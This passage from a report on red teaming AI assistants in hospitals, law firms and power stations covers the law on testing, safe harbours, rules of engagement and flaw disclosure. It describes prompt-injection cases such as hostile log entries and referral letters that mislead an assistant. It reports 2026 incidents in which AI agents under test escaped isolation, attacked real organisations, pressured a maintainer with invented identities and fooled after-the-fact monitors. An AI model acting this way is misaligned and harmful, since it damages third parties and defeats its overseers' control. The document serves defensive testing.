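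In May 2026 six agencies, including CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December guidance for OT, but it goes further than that guidance on testing. It recommends red teaming agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before deployment, and repeating red team exercises and penetration tests afterwards. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to let system designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. The agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

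In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write more specific guidance, a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. They want it to emphasise resistance to adversarial input, rigorous testing and systems that fail safely. Like the framework it builds on, the profile would be voluntary for operators.

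### What the sector rules require

Some infrastructure operators also have binding security duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which are mandatory for the high-voltage grid in the United States and parts of Canada. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many essential services. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

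| Rule | Whom it covers | Security testing | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | A vulnerability assessment every 15 months for higher-impact systems, and an active one every 36 months for the most important control centres | None in the testing requirements |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health | Procedures for assessing whether security measures work, with no particular test named | Encouraged as a tool for defenders |
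| IEC 62443 | Suppliers, installers and operators that adopt it | For suppliers, tests of security features and defences, searches for vulnerabilities, and penetration tests | None in the testing requirements |

Only IEC 62443 expressly calls for penetration testing, and none of the three requires red teaming of an AI system. They also lack an equivalent of the threat-led tests of live systems that EU law requires of some large financial firms.

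The grid standards' testing requirements could easily not apply to the boiler assistant. The standards classify systems by how much damage their failure could do to the grid, and most power stations below 1,500 megawatts fall into the lowest category, which the regular vulnerability assessments don't cover. At larger stations, the rules focus on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that can cut the boiler's water supply might meet that definition. One that drafts work orders probably wouldn't, because a missed safety test may do no harm for months. The 15-minute limit is a sensible way to identify systems that need urgent protection, but it is poorly suited to attacks carried out through work orders.

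A station required to perform the assessment could still miss the hostile log entry, just as a hospital's penetration test could miss a hostile letter.

NIS2 is broader but less specific. An electricity producer must manage the risks to its systems and check that its precautions work, and a regulator can order audits and security scans. A regulator could reasonably ask the operator of a power station that relies on an AI assistant to show that it has tested the assistant with hostile text, but the operator could also reasonably believe that an annual penetration test of its network was enough. Each EU country puts the directive into its own law, so the requirements may vary by country.

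IEC 62443 would help most if the supplier followed it carefully. Its rules for product developers, published in 2018, require much the same four kinds of test as the FDA expects from makers of medical devices. As with the FDA's guidance, a supplier can leave hostile text off its list of threats. A power company can close that gap by naming the threat in its purchase contract.

### Red teaming and hazard analysis

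Long before anyone red-teamed an AI system, engineers were looking for ways that industrial plants could fail. A common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which began in the chemical industry in the 1960s. A group of engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a boiler's water pipe, they list what could stop the water, what would happen next and which safeguards would respond.

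They can then estimate how often a failure would get past every safeguard. Suppose the boiler loses its water supply once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. The boiler would then overheat about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year).

This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but the hostile log entry breaks that assumption. While the deception lasts, the operator ignores every low-level alarm. Skipping one yearly test also roughly doubles the trip's average chance of failing, because a hidden fault can persist for up to two years. The estimate becomes once in 500 years (0.1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year), 20 times as often as before. The figures are invented, but a single passage of text can weaken two safeguards that engineers have counted separately.

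Hazard analysis covers consequences thoroughly but usually treats causes as accidents. A HAZOP team might list "gauge reads wrong" without asking who would benefit from making people believe the false reading. A red team asks that question and can show that a particular attack works. But it has time to try only a few routes, and testers who know language models well may not realise that getting the assistant to close a test order matters more than getting it to produce insults.

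ASD's ACSC recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed at MIT, and its security version, STPA-Sec. Engineers first list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for control actions that would be dangerous if given wrongly, left out, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. For the assistant, one such action is closing the trip's test order when nobody has tested the trip.

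The station could give that list to the red team as its objectives. This would be a better start than a general collection of injections, since most of those are designed to steal data or make a model say something forbidden. The red team should still have time to follow its own ideas, because engineers can overlook a dangerous action.

### What test benches and simulated plants can show

Testing a live plant can cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre, described a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

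Much of the testing of an AI assistant doesn't require a physical plant. The station can give a copy of the assistant old maintenance logs, with and without hostile passages, and compare the work orders it drafts. It can repeat this hundreds of times without affecting any equipment. For an assistant that only summarises or drafts, these tests cover almost everything except how people respond to its output.

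Testing an assistant that can act requires a simulated plant. Misra and colleagues feed each proposed action into a simulation of a chemical reactor or a distillation column and check whether conditions stay within safe limits. The evaluator, not the AI, decides how long the simulation runs, so that delayed damage counts. An action that fails any safety check is ineligible, no matter how well it scores otherwise. When the evidence is poor, holding, checking or asking a person can also count as correct. This is useful for testing injection, because an assistant shouldn't lose marks for stopping when it doubts a strange log entry.

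A test bench adds real controllers, and sometimes real machinery, in a laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, used one to study AI as an attacker. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. These results show that a bench can reveal how far an attack would get and whether it would move equipment, although the study did not test prompt injection.

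Bench tests can also show that physical damage is possible when people might otherwise doubt it. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by operating its circuit breakers remotely. Few utilities can afford to destroy equipment for a test, so they have to rely on a shared laboratory or the supplier.

A failure on a bench or in a simulator is good evidence that the live plant may have the same problem, but a pass is much weaker evidence. This is because a simulated boiler behaves as its designers assumed, while the real one may have a sticking valve, a replacement sensor from another maker or a cable missing from the drawings. A simulation also can't show that the relief valve on site will open. Misra and colleagues warn that no result from their framework amounts to safety certification or permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

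The last tests on the copy should check whether staff catch false information. Many power stations already train operators on simulators, so an instructor could include a few manipulated summaries and see which operators check the gauge. The station could also put a false test record for an imaginary trip in a batch of draft orders and see whether the supervisor signs it.

The test environment needs to be sealed, because AI agents broke into real systems during several security tests in 2026. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that US agencies had published voluntary advice on securing such environments. The advice is addressed to developers of the most advanced models, but there is even more reason to keep a test bench at a power station disconnected from the plant.

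The fallback needs testing as well. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that US policy on AI security should make operational resilience a central aim. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the report cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Switching off an AI assistant doesn't necessarily mean running the plant by hand, because the older automation may still work. But a station that has reorganised its maintenance around the assistant should find out in advance how it would manage for a week without it.

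### How much evidence there is of real attacks

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a prompt injection disrupting physical operations at a power station, waterworks or other infrastructure site. In the closest demonstration, in 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to open window shutters and switch on a boiler in a home. This showed that text can operate equipment through a language model, but a home assistant lacks the separate controllers and automatic shutdowns of an industrial plant.

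Reports of "AI attacks" on infrastructure usually describe attackers using AI to write their tools. In August 2026, US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The victim of such an attack doesn't need to be using AI, so testing an assistant for prompt injection would not help.

Some of the most serious recent attacks may not have involved AI on either side. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been connected to the internet. In August, the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks known by then (*Autonomous AI attacks near the "kinetic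 disaster" red line*, 2026).

The lack of injection cases is partly reassuring, because language models mostly work away from the machinery and an attacker who can log in with a default password doesn't need to deceive a model. But investigators could also miss an injection. If an injection led someone to skip a safety test and a boiler failed months later, investigators would probably blame poor maintenance unless the station had kept the original log entry and the assistant's draft.

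A small water company with exposed controllers should therefore secure them before paying for an AI red team. Those priorities change once an operator uses a language model for maintenance or control. The operator should test a copy of the assistant with false log entries, which costs little, before letting the assistant close any safety orders.

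## Permission to test, and keeping the test from doing damage

A tester who hides an instruction in a referral letter does what an attacker would do, and a successful test may have the same result as an attack. The main legal difference is permission. The cardiology assistant runs on the hospital's network, a developer's software and another company's model, and it reads the records of patients who may not know it exists. The hospital therefore can't give a tester all the permission they need. Even an authorised test can go wrong. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

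### Computer misuse, copyright and contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which OpenEvidence used against its rivals, is the main US law on hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and the computer's owner can sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law's ban on exceeding authorised access. It held that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose.

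That decision helps a tester who only types strange requests into a tool they are allowed to use. It helps less when the test succeeds. If a hostile letter makes the assistant open another patient's record, the tester may have reached data they had no right to see. Courts don't seem to have settled whether the tester or the assistant accessed the record.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a charge by itself. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

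The policy binds only federal prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out that it has no effect on civil liability, so a company can still sue a tester whom prosecutors decline to charge. The definition also refers to security flaws. A hostile letter plainly tests for one, but a check on whether the assistant grades women's chest pain as less urgent than men's is harder to fit under the definition, although that flaw could hurt just as many patients.

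Testers could also fall foul of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the ban on circumventing access controls that OpenEvidence invoked against Pathway. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2024 researchers asked for one that would cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful output. In US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office recommended refusing it, largely because she thought the researchers didn't need it. She considered three barriers that they said they had to get around:

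- **Account checks.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is using valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the user lacked permission.
- **Rate limits.** These ask users to slow down. They don't require a password or anything else to gain access, so they don't control access in the sense the law means.
- **Guardrails.** These include filters, hidden instructions and safety training. The system appears to process an adversarial prompt like any other, so the prompt does not disable or bypass them as technical measures.

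The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, and testers probably gained more from it than they lost when the exemption was denied. But the office called parts of the evidence thin and warned that breaking the login system itself could still violate section 1201, and its recommendation doesn't bind courts. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.

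The office concluded that the real obstacle for researchers was the companies' control over their own services. Companies exercise that control through contracts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited most research into sensitive flaws, and that a company could enforce them by closing the researcher's account or suing. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work, and replacing the lost accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars.

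### Promises not to sue

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises, one legal and one technical.

Under the legal promise, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make no claim under section 1201. It would waive any terms of use that forbid the research, and if somebody else sued the researcher, it would make it known that the work was done in good faith. Under the technical promise, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it suspended one, and have independent reviewers decide who gets special access. The technical promise matters because researchers who lose their accounts can't do the work, even if they can't be sued.

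In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. If a flaw exposed somebody else's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

The hardest question is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves, so researchers couldn't know in advance whether the promise would protect them. Longpre and colleagues wanted the decision to depend on what the researcher had done, judged afterwards and, if necessary, in court.

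OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety in response to a draft of the proposal. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief by some of the same researchers, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. An organisation that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties pursue them. These commitments cover only AI systems the organisation owns or controls.

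An organisation has to opt in to this AI framework, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary software by default for new customers. Adopting the framework doesn't widen the list of systems open to testing, so a hospital that lists only its public website hasn't authorised anyone to attack the referral assistant. The hospital can't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith. If the hospital and the tester disagree, they should look to common best practices, but the framework doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

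| Protection | What it authorises | Whom it binds | What it cannot waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Good-faith research into security flaws | Federal prosecutors | Civil claims, state charges and account suspensions |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Good-faith research into any flaw, including output that usage policies forbid | Companies that choose to adopt it | Criminal charges and other people's claims |
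| HackerOne's framework, 2026 | Good-faith AI research on the systems listed | Organisations that adopt it, for systems they own or control | Criminal charges and other people's claims |
| A contract for one test | Whatever the parties write down | The parties who sign | Criminal charges and the rights of anyone who hasn't signed |

A company's permission can help a tester facing a hacking charge, because lack of authorisation is part of the offence, but it can't make other illegal acts legal. Longpre and colleagues give the example of getting an image generator to produce material that is a crime to create, and suggest that only legislation could reliably protect testers in such cases.

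### The chain of permission

Suppose the hospital hires a security firm to send hostile letters to the cardiology assistant. The hospital can authorise tests of its own network, staff and post room, but not an attack on the developer's servers, which may hold other hospitals' data. Its contract with the developer may also forbid security testing altogether. The developer can waive that term, but it rents the model from a supplier whose usage policy may ban attempts to defeat safeguards.

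A hospital could easily forget the model supplier because the two never deal with each other directly. The supplier would see a stream of hostile text arriving through the developer's account. If it suspended the account, the assistant could stop working at every hospital that uses it. The technical half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal is meant to prevent such suspensions, but it binds only suppliers that have adopted it.

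Permission from one organisation to test an AI system doesn't automatically bind the others that supply or run it. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that a model's owner may take part in a research programme while the businesses that run the model on their own platforms do not. A tester who relied on the model company's invitation would therefore have no permission to attack a clinic's assistant. Likewise, a hospital's consent doesn't bind the model company.

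Patients have rights that none of these organisations can waive for them. Under US health-privacy law, a hospital can normally let a contractor handle identifiable records if the contractor has signed an agreement to protect them. Someone who answers a public invitation to test has signed no such agreement. If a test exposes a diagnosis, the hospital's promise not to sue the tester doesn't stop the patient from suing the hospital. HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help show that a tester's access was not a reportable data breach under some privacy laws, but says the law is uncertain. A hospital should ask its privacy lawyers before the test whether such access would have to be reported, since some of these laws set short deadlines for reporting a breach.

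A law firm has a similar chain of permissions. Its clients have a right to confidentiality, and a court order may limit who can see the documents that an opponent has handed over. The firm's consent alone doesn't let an outside tester read confidential client information or those documents. At a power station, the equipment's maker and the grid operator may both have a say, and security rules may restrict who can access the control systems.

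The easiest way to reduce the number of parties whose permission is needed is to test a copy of the system that contains no real records. Patients, clients and opponents then have little at stake, and the hospital needs written permission only from the developer, the model supplier and anyone else whose computers the copy runs on. The permission should name the systems, dates and accounts that the testers will use, and say that the supplier won't suspend those accounts during the test. A hospital will find this permission much easier to get before it buys the system than afterwards.

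### Competitors and exposed records

A company might fear that a safe harbour for researchers would also protect its competitors. OpenEvidence accused rivals' staff of posing as doctors to extract its system prompt, and someone accused of this could claim to have been doing research.

In principle, the definition of good faith requires that access be solely for testing or correcting a flaw, and that the findings be used mainly to improve safety or security. A rival that uses what it learns to build its own product does not meet this definition. Longpre and colleagues add that a safe harbour would leave malicious users as exposed to lawsuits as they are now, because good faith depends on conduct and is judged afterwards.

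This answer is weaker when motives are mixed. A rival's engineer might find a real flaw, report it properly and also remember how the prompt was written. The company would struggle to prove how the rival used that knowledge, and its promise not to sue would make it hesitate to investigate. But if the company alone could judge good faith, it could treat any unwelcome critic as a competitor. A better solution would be to require testers to say who employs them and bar them from using extracted text for anything except the report. These terms would barely restrict honest researchers, and any tester who lied about their employer would no longer be protected from a lawsuit.

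The risk to patients' records is a stronger objection. The duty to stop and delete begins only after the tester has seen a record, and deleting the copy does little for a patient whose diagnosis a stranger has read. The duty also depends on a person noticing the record and stopping, but a program that makes thousands of attempts could retrieve many records before anyone looks at the log.

A hospital should therefore not invite the public to attack a system that holds live records. It could give outsiders a copy filled with invented patients and let only firms under contract test the live system. Outsiders would then miss some flaws that exist only in the live system. The hospital can still learn about some of these by extending its promise to anyone who comes across such a flaw by accident, stops and reports it.

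### Tests that broke into real systems

The strongest evidence that tests need limits comes from AI companies and a government institute. Unlike the hospital's test, theirs measured how well models can hack, so the testers told the models to attack something and turned off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models then attacked real organisations that had not agreed to be tested.

#### Hugging Face

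In July 2026 OpenAI announced that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

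METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests.

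#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and in September Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first review had missed. All four happened in environments built by the same outside company. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

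In one incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack shared its name with a real one. The model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

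In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

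#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its technical report, quoted by Willison, covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times, across 10 of the runs according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. In the most serious case, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

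The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Dunton, neither model is commercially available in the configuration the institute tested.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua, the state says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits, and penalties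 of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke a hacking law. The suit also shows why a safe harbour would be little use to an organisation whose test escapes. OpenAI didn't need permission to test its own models, but Hugging Face had never given it permission. A hospital whose test damaged a neighbouring clinic's system would face the same problem, probably in an ordinary negligence claim.

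#### How far these cases apply to a hospital

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A clinician who pastes thirty invented letters into a copy of the cardiology assistant runs almost no risk of this kind. The risk rises if the hospital hires a firm that uses its own AI agents as attackers, particularly if their safeguards have been reduced. As automated red teaming becomes normal, more hospitals will hire such firms, perhaps without knowing that they use AI agents.

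A simpler danger comes from the assistant's own actions. If a hostile letter makes it email a record to an outside address, and both the record and the email system are real, the tester has caused the kind of data breach the test was meant to prevent. An invented referral left in the real queue could also take an appointment from a patient.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written limits that testers and the organisation agree before a test. Each rule below responds to something that went wrong in 2026. Several come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out what the company now asks of outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

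#### Isolation

The testers should attack a copy of the assistant whose tools can't affect real systems. The copy would have its own referral queue, an email system that delivers nothing and accounts with no rights on the real network. Anthropic wants the test environment to have no internet access by default and only one outside connection, to the model itself. It also wants testers to check the configuration before every evaluation, because in its own incidents both companies had assumed that the environment was sealed.

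OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so a correct configuration may not be enough either. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access. A hospital with two security staff can't run this check, but it can ask the testing firm for the results. It should ask for more evidence from a firm that uses attacking agents than from one whose staff write the letters by hand.

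#### Invented records and names

Every patient, client or maintenance report in the test should be invented. The attack on the wrong company shows that the testers also need to check invented names against real ones. The hospital could give its invented patients record numbers that it never issues to real patients, which would make a stray test record easy to find and delete. The testers should check that the invented family doctors don't have a real practice's email address.

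Invented letters are often neater than real ones, so a test that uses them may miss flaws that appear only with crooked scans or handwritten notes. Removing the names from real letters doesn't fully protect patients' privacy, because an unusual illness can still identify someone. Clinicians could instead write realistic letters and put them through the clinic's own scanner.

#### Scope

The written scope should list what the testers and their programs may access and what they may do there. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that the model has no internet access may be false, and a model that does get online may treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise too.

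It also tells testers to confirm that each task is possible. An agent that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another one, as happened in at least two of Anthropic's cases. If the copy of the referral queue has crashed, the test should wait until somebody repairs it.

Clear warnings help some models more than others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 kept attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the setting was real. Writing the scope carefully is therefore worthwhile, but it can't replace isolating the test.

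#### Stop conditions

Anthropic's runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, too long to leave unreviewed until the following week. Anthropic now asks for continuous monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run when a model goes outside its scope.

The monitor should give more weight to events than to the model's explanation of them. When Anthropic tried its newer after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and missed the incident. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. At the clinic, the run should stop automatically if the copy contacts an unlisted address or handles a record number outside the invented range. A person should stop it if real care slows down or a staff member is about to act on an invented case.

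#### Notice to third parties

The developer, the model supplier and any company that hosts the system should know when the test will happen and whom to call. The hospital also needs a list of outside organisations that a failure could affect, such as family doctors' practices and the regional records network, with a telephone number for each. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the evaluation company and the affected organisations on 27 July. That delay may be reasonable for a company reviewing old transcripts, but a hospital watching a live test should call within an hour.

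Warning staff about a test makes it harder to learn whether they would normally catch a manipulated summary, because people who expect a test look harder. The hospital could give the date only to the head of cardiology and the patient-safety lead, and tell other staff that tests will happen during the year. One of the two should be present whenever a false summary reaches a cardiologist, and should step in before anyone treats a real patient or delays their care because of it.

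#### A named person responsible

Anthropic blamed the open internet connection partly on a misunderstanding between itself and the company that built the environment. Each could believe the other had checked. One named person at the organisation being tested should therefore approve the scope in writing, confirm that the testers have checked the isolation, and stay reachable until the test ends. That person must be able to stop the test without asking anyone, and shouldn't be the manager who needs a good result to launch the assistant. The testing firm should name a counterpart, but the hospital remains responsible to its patients.

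| Rule | Hospital | Law firm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A copy with its own referral queue and no outgoing email | A copy that can't open client files or file documents with a court | A copy or simulator with no connection to the plant |
| Invented material | Patients with record numbers that the hospital never issues | A made-up claim between made-up parties | False log entries about equipment that doesn't exist |
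| Stop when | A real record appears, or care slows down | A real client's document appears, or a draft is about to leave the firm | Any command or work order reaches real equipment or staff |
| Tell beforehand | Developer, model supplier and patient-safety lead | Developer, model supplier and the partner in charge of client confidentiality | Developer, equipment maker, shift supervisor and, for a live test, the grid operator |
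| Person responsible | A senior clinician or safety officer, advised by the security team | A partner who is not working on the purchase | The engineer in charge of plant safety |

The utility has the least room for error because a stray test can stop physical equipment, as at the gas utility described earlier. Many of its engineers already use written permits for dangerous work, so a test of the control-room assistant could go through the same procedure.

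A small organisation can apply these rules in proportion to what it is testing. A two-lawyer firm that runs an invented claim through its drafting assistant needs the supplier's permission by email, a test account with no client files, and one partner who makes sure the draft never leaves the office. If the assistant can also send email or search the firm's archive, the supplier should provide a separate copy for the test. If the firm can't get one, it should turn those functions off before testing.

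## Reporting and repairing flaws: AI compared with software

Finding a flaw helps patients only if someone who can repair it hears about it. Software companies and independent testers have spent about 30 years working out how to report flaws. Their usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the tester reports a flaw privately to the supplier and publishes it once the supplier has had time to fix it. Testers can follow the same steps for AI flaws, but some of the steps rely on assumptions that often fail for language models.

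### The steps for ordinary software

Suppose the cardiology clinic's testers discover that a damaged file can crash the program that converts scanned letters into text, and that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. The program contains no AI. Its flaw would normally go through six steps:

1. The testers report it privately to the program's maker and agree when they will publish, often 90 days later.
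2. The maker's engineers confirm it by opening the same file in the same version and seeing the same crash.
3. The maker or a coordinating body gives it a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
4. Someone scores its severity from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
5. The maker writes a patch, a small update that removes the flaw.
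6. The maker and the testers publish the details and notify users, and the hospital checks whether it runs an affected version.

The catalogue is growing quickly, with the security specialist Jerry Gamblin expecting 70,135 new numbers in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI tools that search for flaws add to the pressure. Notes from a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue, describe software maintainers struggling with duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws that an AI had made up. A genuine report about a hostile letter may end up in the same queue.

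### The same steps for a hostile letter

If the testers find that a hidden line in a referral letter makes the assistant grade an urgent case as routine, they first have to decide whom to tell. The developer wrote the system prompt, another company supplies the model, and other products built on that model may have the same flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI researchers who had found flaws affecting several companies and asked where to report them. There were often several places, each with its own form. The companies seldom pass reports on to competitors, so a tester who reports to only one of them may leave the others exposed.

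Confirming the flaw is harder because a model's answers vary. If the letter works one time in 20, a supplier that tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and its engineers could then close the report in good faith. They would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The testers should therefore report how many times they tried the letter, how often it worked, the date, and the model version. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users of a hosted model often can't see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the supplier changes the model.

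The people who run the CVE catalogue have found it difficult to decide which AI flaws should get a number. Their AI working group asked its members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a guide that covered prompt injection. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group thinks most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. Numbering flaws by application works for the clinic, since the developer decided what the assistant may do with a letter. It works less well if the same line succeeds against 50 products, because each developer might need a separate number for a single weakness in the model.

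Prompt injections get catalogue numbers when they resemble ordinary software flaws. The catalogue's companion list of weakness types has an entry for them, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one such flaw, published in August 2026, that let a hostile prompt bypass the human approval step in an Amazon toolkit for AI agents. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixed it.

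#### Scoring the harm

CVSS combines how easy an attack is with what it damages. In version 3.1, the damage depends on three ratings, for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each is worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the formula is:

damage = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

An attack that anyone can carry out remotely, without an account or any help from the user, gets the maximum of 3.9 for ease. If the hostile letter fully controls the urgency grade, integrity (I) is 0.56, and confidentiality and availability are 0. This adds 3.6 for damage, which brings the score to 7.5. A hidden line in a restaurant review that fully controls the star rating in an AI summary would also score 7.5.

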